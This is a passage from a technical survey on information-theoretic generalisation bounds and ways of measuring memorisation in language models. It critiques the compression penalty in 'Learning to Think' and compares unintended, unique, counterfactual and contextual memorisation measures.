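The number of weights no longer appears in the bound, but it still affects how much total noise the bound requires. With 10,000 examples and a gap of 0.1, a run may store up to 200 nats. Over 1,000 updates, that is 0.2 nats each, so the noise in each weight has to be at least 1.58 times the length of the longest gradient step. In an adapter with 3 million weights, the noise across all the weights would then be about 2,700 times as long as that step. If the total noise is only as long as the longest gradient step, the first ceiling allows (d/2) ln 2 nats, or about a million nats, per update.

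A shrinking step size lowers the bound but doesn't solve this problem. Pensia and colleagues consider a common choice, where the step size is c/t for a constant c and the noise variance equals the step size. The bound on the gap then grows only with the square root of ln T. With L = 1, c = 1, 10,000 examples and three epochs of one example per update, the bound is 0.017. But in the thousandth update of an adapter with 3 million weights, the gradient can move the weights by at most 0.001, while the noise moves them by about 55.

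The theorem also covers any result computed from the sequence of weights, such as an average over the last few updates, and the loss need not be convex. It still holds with momentum, but the upper bound on the information doubles. The batches can follow any rule that does not depend on the current weights. A reward-based run can meet this condition even though the model writes its own attempts, because each attempt depends only on the prompt, the weights and fresh randomness. A run does not meet the condition if it keeps choosing prompts that are hard for the current model.

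Ordinary fine-tuning adds no noise, and Pensia and colleagues point out that their results do not apply to it. As σₜ shrinks to zero, their upper bound grows to infinity. The random order of the batches does not help their proof, because the previous weights and the batch determine the new weights exactly. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* describes later work that tightened the bounds for noisy training and developed others for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. One refinement, in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019), uses the information the weights share with individual examples instead of with the whole training set.

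These ceilings depend on settings such as the step size and the amount of noise, so two runs with the same settings get the same ceiling, even if one trains on a single sentence repeated a thousand times and the other on a thousand different sentences. A penalty meant to steer training has to depend on what each particular update does.

### The reward in Learning to Think

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize extra reasoning. *Learning to Think* (Wang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*) first measured how much of this reasoning two small models needed. The researchers cut each chain short at up to 30 points and made the model answer immediately, using the 4,428 competition problems in Omni-MATH. Accuracy peaked after about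 16 to 20 segments and then declined. On average, the models used more than twice as many tokens as they needed.

Their method uses markers to divide the reasoning into segments and gives each segment a reward of its own. Let x be the question, zₖ the k-th reasoning segment, and sₖ the context before it, meaning the question and the earlier segments. The reward for the segment is

rₖ = [J(sₖ, zₖ) − J(sₖ)] − β[I(θₖ;sₖ) − I(θₖ₋₁;sₖ₋₁)]

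where J is the probability that the model answers correctly from a given context, and θₖ₋₁ and θₖ are the weights before and after the update for the segment. The first bracket is the fitting gain and the second is the compression penalty. Suppose that a segment raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.55 and the weights take on 0.05 nats. With β at 0.6, the value used in the experiments, the reward is 0.15 − 0.03 = 0.12. Training maximises the reward for the final answer, which is 1 if correct and 0 if not, plus the segment rewards multiplied by a weight α of 0.8.

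In theory, the fitting gain is the increase in another conditional mutual information, I(θ;Y|X), which measures how much information the weights give about the correct answer Y once the question X is known. Wang and colleagues replace it with the change in J because the original requires too much computation. They calculate J in two passes through the model, one with the segment in the context and one without it, and leave the weights unchanged. The result therefore measures how useful the text is, not what the weights have learned.

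They defend the replacement by arguing that accuracy and mutual information move in the same direction, but the two don't always do so. On yes-or-no questions, the outputs of a model that is always wrong carry as much information about the correct answers as those of a model that is always right. Accuracy is arguably the better thing to reward, but rewarding it leaves the compression penalty as the only part of the reward that concerns information in the weights.

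The penalty uses I(θ;sₖ), the mutual information between the weights and the context. Wang and colleagues describe it as a measure of "task-specific idiosyncrasies" and say that a larger value means a greater risk of overfitting. But plain mutual information also includes information about general methods that would help on new problems. The model also writes part of the context, so I(θ;sₖ) differs from the information about a fixed training set in Xu and Raginsky's theorem.

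Unlike the terms in the chain rule, the penalty is a net change. If one could compute it exactly, the intermediate values would cancel over a chain of K segments, and the total would be β[I(θ_K;s_K) − I(θ₀;s₀)], which depends only on the first and last values. The estimate the method uses behaves very differently.

### From mutual information to a squared step

Computing the full penalty takes too many operations for a model with billions of weights. Wang and colleagues therefore first represent the weights by a much shorter list of numbers, using singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large matrix by one of low rank. If the list is 1% as long as the original, the final calculation with the Fisher matrix takes about 10,000 times fewer operations.

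Next they assume that the prior and posterior over these numbers are Gaussian and have the same covariance. The KL divergence is then

½(θ − θ₀)ᵀP(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the centre of the prior and P is the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance. With a single weight, P is one divided by the variance. The published derivation drops the ½ and divides by the number of attempts. Both are constant factors that the choice of β can absorb.

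The penalty for an update is the difference between this expression at θₖ and at θₖ₋₁. Writing δ for the step θₖ − θₖ₋₁, the derivation simplifies the difference to δᵀPδ. It then replaces P with the Fisher information matrix, on the grounds that a Gaussian fitted to the peak of the posterior has roughly that precision. Finally it estimates the Fisher matrix from g, the gradient of the log probability of the sampled segment. The result is

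I(θₖ;sₖ) − I(θₖ₋₁;sₖ₋₁) ≈ δᵀ(ggᵀ)δ

This is cheap to compute. It needs one gradient and one step, and no matrix has to be inverted.

### The missing linear term

The simplification to δᵀPδ is a mistake. Let a = θₖ₋₁ − θ₀ be the distance that the weights have already moved from the centre of the prior. Keeping the ½, the exact difference is

½(a + δ)ᵀP(a + δ) − ½aᵀPa = aᵀPδ + ½δᵀPδ

The published formula omits the first term on the right, which is linear in the step. The derivation correctly writes the difference as the product of δ and 2a + δ, but then replaces 2a + δ with δ on the grounds that the steps are small. Smaller steps make the relative error larger, because halving the step halves the linear term but cuts the quadratic term to a quarter. For a small enough step, the omitted term accounts for nearly all of the change.

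A model with one weight, precision 1 and a prior centred at 0 shows the effect. Moving the weight from 1 to 1.1 raises the KL divergence by ½(1.21 − 1) = 0.105 nats, and moving it from 1 to 0.9 lowers the divergence by ½(1 − 0.81) = 0.095 nats. The estimate, with the same factor of ½, is ½(0.1)² = 0.005 nats in both cases.

| Path of the weight | Exact change (nats) | Sum of estimates (nats) |
|---|---|---|
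| 1 to 1.1 in one step | +0.105 | 0.005 |
| 1 to 0.9 in one step | −0.095 | 0.005 |
| 0 to 1 in one step | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 in ten steps of 0.1 | +0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0 to 1 in a hundred steps of 0.01 | +0.5 | 0.005 |
| 1 to 1.1 and back, five times | 0 | 0.05 |

The estimate is right only for the step that starts at the centre of the prior. Its total over a run depends on how many updates training takes to reach the final weights. If a run reached the same weights with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many updates, the estimated total would fall by a factor of ten, although the weights would store just as much information. If a run keeps moving in one direction by equal steps, the exact charge for the hundredth update is 199 times the estimate. The estimate also has the wrong sign whenever an update moves the weights back towards the prior, because the exact charge is then negative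 and the estimate, being a square, cannot be.

The errors cancel on average if each step is independent of the earlier ones and has an average of zero, as in a random walk. The linear terms then average out, and the sum of the estimates has the right expected value. But updates that keep lowering the loss tend to share a direction, so their linear terms add up.

Wang and colleagues give a theorem that is supposed to limit the error. For a short list of d numbers, K segments and N attempts per segment, it puts the error, with probability at least 1 − p, below

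(M/6)B³ + √[8 ln(4·2ᵈ/p) / (NK)]

Here B is the length of the longest step and M is a limit on the third derivatives. Neither part of the error bound accounts for the missing term. The proof expands the log probability of the sampled text, which is a different function from the stored information, and carries over only the second-order term. In the example with one weight, the precision is constant, so the first part is zero, and enough samples make the second part arbitrarily small. The theorem would then imply an error close to zero, but the actual error for the step from 1 to 1.1 is about 0.1 nats.

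The second part is also large in practice. With d = 1,000, bringing it down to 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 558,000 sampled segments.

### What the estimate measures

For a small step, ½δᵀFδ is close to the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the update. The penalty therefore discourages updates that change the predictions much, regardless of what the weights were before the update. *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck* uses a formula of the same form, but with δ as the change in the weights since the start of training, because measuring stored information relative to a fixed prior requires the total change. *Learning to Think* in effect moves the prior to the latest weights after every update, so each new penalty leaves out the changes already penalized in earlier updates.

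Adding up such charges makes sense if every update adds fresh noise. Suppose the weight in the example moves from 0 to 1 in ten steps of 0.1, and each step adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. After ten steps, the noise has a variance of 10. The KL divergence for a move of 1 is then ½ × 1/10 = 0.05 nats, which is exactly the sum of the estimates. Pensia and colleagues analyse this situation, and their charge of η²L²/(2σ²) is the largest value that ½δᵀPδ can take when the precision is 1/σ². *Learning to Think* adds no such noise, so their guarantee does not apply to it.

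Using a single sampled gradient narrows the measurement further. Since δᵀ(ggᵀ)δ is the square of g·δ, and g·δ is roughly the change in the log probability of the sampled segment, the penalty is roughly the square of that change. If an update multiplies or divides the segment's probability by 1.35, the log probability changes by 0.3 and the penalty before multiplying by β is about 0.09. An update that leaves this segment's probability unchanged incurs no penalty, even if it alters the model's predictions for every other text. The method reduces this problem by averaging over several attempts, but with only a handful of gradients, the penalty can reflect changes in only a handful of directions.

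This measure can still be a reasonable penalty. Limits on how fast a model's predictions may change are common in reinforcement learning, and GRPO already has one. But it is a poor measure of how much a model has stored since training began. A model could memorise the whole training set over many small updates without triggering an alarm based on it.

### How squared steps relate to the total

The squared steps do set a limit on the total if one multiplies by the number of updates. Rostami, Chen and Hosseini (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, derive this for a prior centred on the pretrained weights and a posterior of the same shape centred on the fine-tuned ones. After T updates,

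KL(posterior‖prior) ≤ (γT/2) Σₜ δₜᵀFₜδₜ

where Fₜ is the Fisher matrix at update t. The sum is sometimes called the energy of the path, by analogy with physics. The constant γ allows for changes in the Fisher matrix during training, and it is 1 if the curvature along the steps stays the same.

The factor T comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In one dimension, the square of a sum of T numbers is at most T times the sum of their squares. For the ten steps from 0 to 1, the estimates add up to 0.05 nats and the bound is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, exactly the estimate for the whole move. For the weight that moves back and forth between 1 and 1.1, the bound is also 0.5, but the net change is 0. If only the squared steps are known, the estimate for the net change could be anywhere from 0 to T times the sum of the per-step estimates.

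This partly defends *Learning to Think*. If the number of updates is fixed, smaller squared steps lower the upper bound on the KL divergence. But to keep a run of 1,000 updates under 200 nats with γ = 1, ½δᵀFδ has to average no more than 0.0002 nats per update, a thousandth of what the noise-based bound allows.

Rostami and colleagues use the bound to motivate FisherAdapTune, a method that gradually freezes parts of a network during fine-tuning. It freezes groups of weights once the distribution of their Fisher values has stopped changing much, rather than penalizing the energy of the path. In experiments on image models, it averaged 61.6% accuracy across 19 classification tasks, compared with 60.0% for full fine-tuning, while training about a third of the weights at a time on average. In an ablation on eight of the tasks, choosing weights by changes in their Fisher values gave 82.7%, compared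 with 77.8% for choosing them by the size of their updates.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on overfitting, the team trained networks to find cracks in photographs. Keeping more weights trainable improved results on images from the same collection as the training data, but results on images from other collections were best with an intermediate number of trainable weights. This fits the idea that too much adaptation to one source hurts performance elsewhere, though it does not show that the sum of squared steps would have predicted when performance on other collections would start to fall.

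### The algorithm and its results

The published pseudo-code for *Learning to Think* repeats a simple loop:

1. Sample a set of questions.
2. For each reasoning segment of each question, sample several attempts from the current model.
3. Calculate the average segment reward, including the penalty, and the average reward for the final answer.
4. After doing this for all the questions, update the weights.

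The third step computes the penalty from the weights before and after an update, but the weights do not change until the fourth step. If the pseudo-code is followed literally, θₖ and θₖ₋₁ are the same, so δ and the penalty are always zero. Removing the penalty changed the results, so the real program must get a nonzero δ in some way that the pseudo-code omits. It might make a trial update for each segment. If that update followed the segment's own gradient, the penalty would grow with the fourth power of the gradient's length. Longer segments tend to have longer gradients, because the gradient is a sum over tokens, so the penalty would discourage long reasoning whether or not it was related to stored information.

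For the main experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, on 919 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 1989 to 2023. They fine-tuned a second small model on 4,000 problems from another collection and repeated the comparison on a larger model with 7 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, including the 2024 and 2025 AIME. MRT is an earlier method that also rewards progress during reasoning.

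| Fine-tuning method | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% | 62.3% |
| GRPO | 55.0% | 46.0% | 63.3% |
| Length penalty | 50.8% | 42.0% | 59.6% |
| MRT | 55.9% | 47.1% | 64.1% |
| *Learning to Think* | 57.8% | 49.2% | 65.1% |

*Learning to Think* had the highest average for all three models, beating GRPO by 1.8 to 3.2 percentage points. The paper's text also mentions a gain of more than 10% over rewards for the final answer alone, but these averages rise by only 3% to 7% in relative terms. The method needed about half as many tokens as training on final answers and about a fifth fewer than other methods that reward intermediate steps. A plain length penalty lowered accuracy for every model, so shorter answers alone don't explain the gains. On the programming test HumanEval, the method also did better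 than training on final answers and used fewer tokens.

To see which parts of the reward mattered, Wang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time. Without the compression penalty, the model used about 12% more tokens and its accuracy fell somewhat. When they replaced the fitting gain with the score of a separately trained reward model, accuracy fell by about 1.9% and token use rose slightly. Using a random 30% of the layers to estimate the Fisher matrix, instead of using the low-rank approximation, lowered accuracy and made the results less stable.

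The penalty therefore helps, but it probably accounts for a small share of the savings. If training on final answers uses 100 tokens and the full method uses 50, removing the penalty raises the method's use by 12%, to 56. The penalty would then account for 6 of the 50 tokens saved. This comparison is rough because the two percentages come from different tests. The ablation also lacks a version that penalises the exact change in the KL divergence, or one that limits the size of updates without using information theory. Either would have helped to show whether the information-theoretic derivation contributes anything.

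*Learning to Think* was a poster at NeurIPS 2025. Its supplementary materials contain the main code, according to the paper, but its project page lists no code repository. There appears to be no published reply about the missing linear term. Related work measures information outside the weights. In *Think or Not?*, Yong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure how much each step of the written reasoning contributes. In *AIPO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues estimate the mutual information of a model's internal state at each token to decide which tokens to train on. Neither has to estimate how much an update adds to the weights.

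The experiments also don't test the link with overfitting. Wang and colleagues say that the penalty keeps noise and quirks of the task out of the weights, but they report accuracy and token counts only for test problems, not for training problems. The drop in accuracy without the penalty could come from more overfitting, or from longer reasoning that uses up the token limit or introduces errors. The DeepScaleR run would have suited a direct test, because the 919 training problems and the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025 come from the same competition. The test would be whether the gap in accuracy between the two sets grows when the penalty is removed.

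## The view that only example-specific information counts

A model can compress its training data without overfitting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) trains small transformers to divide in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p. For p = 113, the training set is a random half of all possible problems, or 6,328 problems. Encoding an answer by guessing uniformly among the 115 possible output tokens takes log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits, or about 43,000 bits for the whole set. A network that has learned to divide needs almost none of these bits, and it does just as well on the other half of the problems. Treating all 43,000 bits as a sign of overfitting would therefore flag a model with no generalisation gap.

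### Subtracting what the source explains

Let Θ stand for the true source of the data, such as the rules of division or the habits of people who write film reviews. Morris and colleagues define unintended memorisation as the conditional mutual information between the training set and the trained weights once the source is known:

I(W;S|Θ) = H(S|Θ) − H(S|Θ,W)

The paper's notation is I(X;Θ̂|Θ), where X is the data and Θ̂ is the trained model. In the division example, anyone who knows the rules can work out every answer from its question, so the weights provide no further information about the answers.

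The rest of the stored information, I(W;S) − I(W;S|Θ), is what Morris and colleagues call generalisation. Training learns about the source only through the data, so the chain rule gives

I(W;S) = I(W;Θ) + I(W;S|Θ)

Generalisation is therefore the information the weights contain about the source. For example, if the training texts are in one of four equally likely languages and the model learns only which one, it has 2 bits of generalisation and no unintended memorisation.

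This subtraction costs nothing in the theorem that supports limiting stored information. Xu and Raginsky assume that all the examples come from one fixed source, so their I(W;S) already treats the source as known. If the source is uncertain, one can apply the theorem to each possible source and average the results. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so for a loss between 0 and 1 the expected size of the gap is at most

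√(I(W;S|Θ) / (2n))

The upper bound on overfitting stays the same however much a model learns about the source of its training data. This is a strong reason to leave that information out of the measure. The practical estimates in the PAC-Bayes bounds include it, because the squared distance from the pretrained weights grows when the model learns a general skill, such as division, as well as when it learns a detail from a single example, such as a shopkeeper's surname.

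### Adding up over examples

Working with the whole training set at once is impractical, but the examples can be measured one by one. Once the source is known, independent examples carry no information about each other, so H(S|Θ) is the sum of their separate entropies. Once the weights are known too, the examples may become dependent, and their joint entropy is then at most the sum of the separate ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives

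Σᵢ I(W;Xᵢ|Θ) ≤ I(W;S|Θ) ≤ H(W)

where Xᵢ is the i-th example. The sum over examples is thus a lower bound for the data set, and the entropy of the weights is an upper bound.

The lower bound can be far too low. Suppose a model stores only the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. That number carries about 4.4 bits of information about the tosses as a whole but only 0.007 bits about any single toss, so the sum over the tosses is 0.7 bits.

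A different question is how much the weights add about one example for someone who already has all the others. In the coin example, anyone who knows 99 of the tosses can use the total to work out the last one, so the answer is 1 bit per toss and 100 bits in all. For independent examples, this sum is never below the true total. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating informativeness of samples with Smooth Unique Information*, call the quantity the unique information of an example:

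I(W;Xᵢ|S₋ᵢ)

where S₋ᵢ is the training set without example i. To calculate it exactly, one would have to retrain with every possible replacement for the example. They simply leave the example out, which gives an upper bound:

KL(p(w|S) ‖ p(w|S₋ᵢ))

A program with a fixed random seed always produces the same weights, so this KL divergence is normally infinite. Harutyunyan and colleagues get round the problem by imagining Gaussian noise with covariance Σ around the weights. If w and w₋ᵢ are the weights from training with and without the example, the unique information becomes

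½(w − w₋ᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₋ᵢ)

Suppose a model's single weight is the average of 100 numbers, plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. If one number is 10 above the average of the others, removing it moves the weight by 0.1, and the number's unique information is 0.5 nats. A number only 1 above the average of the others has 0.005 nats. When Σ is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, the formula approximates how much the example changed the model's predictions on new inputs.

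### Avoiding the retraining

Training a network again without each example would be far too slow, so Harutyunyan and colleagues replace the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights w₀:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x)ᵀ(w − w₀)

Here f₀(x) is the output of the starting network and ∇f₀(x) says how that output responds to each weight. If the loss is the squared error, the result of training has an exact formula. At the end of training without regularisation, the prediction for a new input x is

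f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X))

where X and Y are the training inputs and their correct outputs. The matrix K contains the dot products between the gradients of the training examples, and k(x) contains the dot products of x's gradient with theirs. Leaving out an example removes its rows and columns from K. A short update of the inverse then gives the new predictions, with no further training.

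The approximation works best when training stays close to w₀, as fine-tuning often does. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared its estimates with actual retraining on 1,000 images per task. For two pretrained networks that distinguished cats from dogs, the estimated and actual changes in predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.90. For a small convolutional network that distinguished the digit 4 from 9, the correlation was 0.88 with pretraining and 0.03 without. Even with pretraining, the correlation for the larger cats-and-dogs network fell to 0.52 when they added a penalty on the distance from w₀.

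Images with the wrong label had more unique information on average, as expected if a network can fit them only by storing their peculiarities. But a model can also memorise an example that has little unique information. If the same document appears twice in the training set, removing one copy changes little, so each copy has little unique information even if the model has memorised the document. Examples with little unique information can also affect accuracy. Removing them had little effect at first, but once more than 80% of the digit images were gone, accuracy was lower than after removing the same number of the most informative ones.

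### One model and one text

Mutual information is an average over imagined runs, whereas people usually want to know what one finished model has stored about one text. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given text. No program can calculate this length for every text, so they estimate it with codelengths. They need the model under study, which gives the text x a probability p(x), and a reference model, which gives it p_ref(x). Someone with access to both would use whichever gave the shorter code. The estimated unintended memorisation is the number of bits this saves compared with using the reference model alone:

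m(x) = max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ p_ref(x))

Consider the sentence "Mr Pettibone sold 17 red apples and 25 green ones, 42 in all", with these invented codelengths in bits:

| Part of the sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettibone | 15 | 3 | 14 |
| 42 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything else | 41 | 26 | 27 |
| Whole sentence | 60 | 30 | 42 |

Fine-tuning has saved 30 bits. The reference model, which was trained on similar problems but not this one, also saves 18 of them, because it has learned the usual wording and how to add. The other 12 bits are unintended memorisation, and 11 of those come from the surname.

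The measure also covers overfitting without word-for-word recall. In the forty film reviews, for example, every favourable one happens to mention the music. If the fine-tuned model gives the correct label of such a review a probability of 0.95, and a reference model with general knowledge of films gives it 0.6, the label contributes log₂(0.95/0.6) = 0.66 bits.

If the reference model is the true source, these savings have a direct connection with the generalisation gap. Let A be the model's average codelength on the training texts, B its average on new texts, and R the average under the source, which should be about the same for both sets. Then

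B − A = (R − A) + (B − R)

The left-hand side is the generalisation gap. The first bracket is the example-specific saving, without the cut-off at zero, and the second is how much longer the model's codes for new texts are than the source's. No model can give new texts shorter codes on average than the true source does, so the second bracket is never negative and the expected gap is at least as large as the saving. General knowledge does not widen the gap in this way, because it shortens the codes for both the training texts and new texts.

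Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, observed both brackets in an artificial language whose source they knew exactly. Each string has six tokens, one from each of six categories of ten. Five categories always come in the same order, and the sixth comes first or last. Guessing among all 60 tokens takes 35.44 bits per string. Someone who knows the grammar needs 1 bit for the position of the sixth category and log₂ 10 bits for each token, or 20.93 bits in total. An average below 20.93 bits on the training strings can come only from information about those strings.

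Early in training, the codelengths of training strings and unseen strings both fell towards 20.93 bits. In the smallest of the three models, they stayed close to that value. In the two larger models, the codelengths of training strings later dropped below it while those of unseen strings rose above it, so these models predicted new strings less well as they stored more about the training strings.

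### Random strings and capacity

Nobody knows the true source of ordinary text. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-style models from scratch on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings had no pattern to learn, so if a model could encode a string in fewer than 704 bits, it had partly memorised that string.

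As the training set grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues take the plateau as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per weight across models of different sizes. A model with a million weights could therefore store about 5,100 such strings in full. If it trained on ten times as many, it would still store about 3.6 million bits in total, but only a tenth as much per string. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 bits (the bf16 format) to 32 bits (fp32) raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits held no training data.

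Capacity depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the size of the model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 3.95 bits per weight when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small pretrained model on random strings. Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per weight when they trained their small transformers on random answers to division problems.

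Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that limited tuning and training time make models appear to store less than they can. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error, allowing up to 40,000 passes through the data. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier work did, the required model size grew much faster with the number of facts than when they also tuned several other settings. They also point out that with a fixed number of updates, each example in a larger data set gets less training. Part of a plateau could therefore come from too little training time rather than too little capacity.

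Even so, Basareh and colleagues' own figure is lower than 3.6, at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for the six largest sets of facts, counting every weight. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Basareh and colleagues required every fact to be correct, whereas the random-string experiments also count partly memorised strings. A capacity figure is best read as the amount stored by a given procedure, and another procedure might store more.

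### Web text and the peak in test loss

Morris and colleagues then trained models of the same kind on web text, again in pieces of 64 tokens, after removing duplicates. They used codelengths from a reference model to express the size of each training set in bits and compare it with the models' capacity. Among models of one size, the loss on new text first rose as the training set grew, peaked when the set contained about as many bits as the model could store, and then fell quickly. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model can store small data sets example by example, but must learn patterns that many examples share once the data exceed its capacity.

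They also tested whether the models could continue a training text word for word. Models trained on small sets could do so for every text. With very large sets, the success rate stayed above zero but was almost exactly the same as for texts the models had never seen, so general knowledge of the language could have accounted for all of the apparent recall.

The peak is consistent with the idea that example-specific information harms predictions on new text, but it does not show that models always memorise first and generalise later. Each point on the curve is a separate model at the end of its training, so the curve compares data sets of different sizes rather than stages of one run. The artificial-language experiment did follow individual runs, and its models learned the grammar from the start.

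Song and Ye also found that spare capacity does not make a model memorise first. Some of their smaller networks could have stored all the training answers, yet they learned to divide new numbers as soon as they succeeded on the training problems. Larger networks succeeded on new problems only after a delay, a pattern known as grokking. Song and Ye explain the difference by whether a network is quicker to memorise the answers or to learn the rule. Larger networks memorise faster, and the delay appears at roughly the size at which memorising random answers takes less time than learning the rule. The 2025 abstract by Morris and colleagues said that grokking begins when capacity fills. The 2026 conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, no longer uses the word "grokking".

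### Predicting membership inference

If a model has little room per example, it should also be hard to tell from the model which texts it trained on. Morris and colleagues tested this with a simple form of membership inference, which guesses that a text was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that rewards both finding the training texts and avoiding false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.5. Their experiments fit the formula

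F1 = ½ [1 + 1.34 / (1 + exp(0.034(r − 33.14)))]

where r is the size of the data set divided by the model's capacity. The score is about 1 when r is close to zero, and it approaches 0.5 as r grows. (The published formula has the ratio the other way up, but the fitted constants give these limits only with r as defined here.)

They fitted the formula to small models and used it to choose training sets for two larger models, aiming for scores of 95%, 75% and 55%.

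| Weights | Training examples | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 95% | 98.0% |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 75% | 65.7% |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 55% | 53.4% |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 95% | 95.9% |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 75% | 71.1% |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 55% | 54.6% |

The predictions are good at both ends, where the curve is fairly flat. In the middle, they are too high by 9.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger. Because the score depends only on the ratio r, a model with 12.6 times as many weights needs 12.6 times as many examples to reach the same predicted score.

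With 64 tokens per example, the last row corresponds to about seven tokens per weight. Developers often train language models on more than a hundred tokens per weight, where the formula predicts that guesses about a typical pretraining text will be no better than chance. Fine-tuning sets are usually far smaller, which suggests that their examples are much easier to identify. However, the formula comes from models trained from scratch, and its constants may not apply to fine-tuning.

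### The choice of reference model

The main objection to this method is that its result depends on the reference model, even when the formula is applied correctly. The 12 bits in the apple example would be 30 if the reference were the model before fine-tuning, because everything learned during the run would then count as memorisation, including the layout of the problems. If the reference had trained on the sentence, it might also predict the surname, and the result could fall to almost zero.

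Morris and colleagues used two kinds of reference model for web text. The first was the same size as the model under study but was trained on much more text, so it represents what a model of that size can learn about the language in general. The second, which they call an oracle, was larger and was trained on the full range of data, so it better approximates the true source of the text.

With the oracle as the reference, total unintended memorisation rose with the size of the training set and then fell. Part of this fall may not be due to forgetting. Suppose a small model still encodes the surname Pettibone in 3 bits and the number 42 in 1 bit, but needs 40 bits for the rest of the sentence because its English is worse than the oracle's. The total is 44 bits, 2 more than the oracle needs, so measured memorisation for the whole sentence is zero even though the model has memorised the surname.

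A reference model of the same size reduces this problem but can cause the opposite error. If the model under study has learned to add and the reference has not, every correct sum in the training set looks memorised. Testing both models on unseen sums from the same source would reveal the mistake, because a model that can add would show the same saving there.

The cut-off at zero creates a smaller distortion. If the two models' codelengths for unseen texts differ by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 bits, the formula still gives an average of 0.8 bits of memorisation per text, or 8,000 bits over 10,000 texts.

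### Retrained models as the reference

A natural reference is the same kind of model, trained in the same way on everything except the example in question. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as

mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

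where accuracy is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. It asks the same question as unique information but gives the answer as a change in accuracy, without a bit count.

To avoid training a separate model for every document, they trained 400 models of about 112 million weights each for each of three text collections. Each model was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, which means that training on it raised accuracy on it by 65 percentage points. A formulaic report about stock options scored 0.04, since a model could learn the same wording from hundreds of similar reports. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score correlated at −0.39 with the number of duplicates. A measure of example-specific information should give low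 scores to text that resembles other documents, so a low score does not prove that a model cannot recite the text.

Averaged over all documents, counterfactual memorisation is by definition the generalisation gap in accuracy, because the first term becomes the accuracy on training documents and the second the accuracy on documents left out of training. For the news collection, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in their training data and 31.1% in separate validation data, a gap of 16.5 points. Individual documents' scores also show which documents are responsible for the gap.

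Training a large model hundreds of times is infeasible. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid this by using the model itself as the reference. They divide the probability of a text's ending, given its own beginning, by the average probability of the same ending after randomly chosen beginnings. On 50 passages from Wikipedia, the logarithm of this ratio correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71. With the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that an older test would label as memorised had endings that were common anyway.

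The method needs no retraining, but a high ratio can come from reasoning rather than memory. The ending "42" is very likely after "17 + 25 =" and unlikely after a random beginning, so a model that can add gets a high ratio even for a sum that wasn't in its training data. A model retrained without that sum would also get it right, so counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero.

Counterfactual memorisation has a weakness of its own in long runs. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that the loss on a left-out text usually falls at first and then rises again as the model memorises other texts. The rise makes the difference between the two models larger, even if the model that trained on the text has learned nothing new about it. Their alternative, contextual memorisation, uses the lowest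 loss that the left-out text ever reaches:

mem(s, e) = (lowest left-out loss − training loss at epoch e) / lowest left-out loss

The contextual score is zero until the training loss drops below that lowest value. Suppose the left-out loss on a text is 2.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4 over four epochs, while the loss of the model that trains on it is 2.0, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3. Counterfactual memorisation, scaled in the same way, begins at the second epoch, because 1.1 is below 1.2. Contextual memorisation begins at the third, when the training loss first falls below 0.9. At the fourth epoch, the counterfactual score is 0.79 and the contextual score is 0.67. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the contextual score never starts earlier than the counterfactual score and is never higher.

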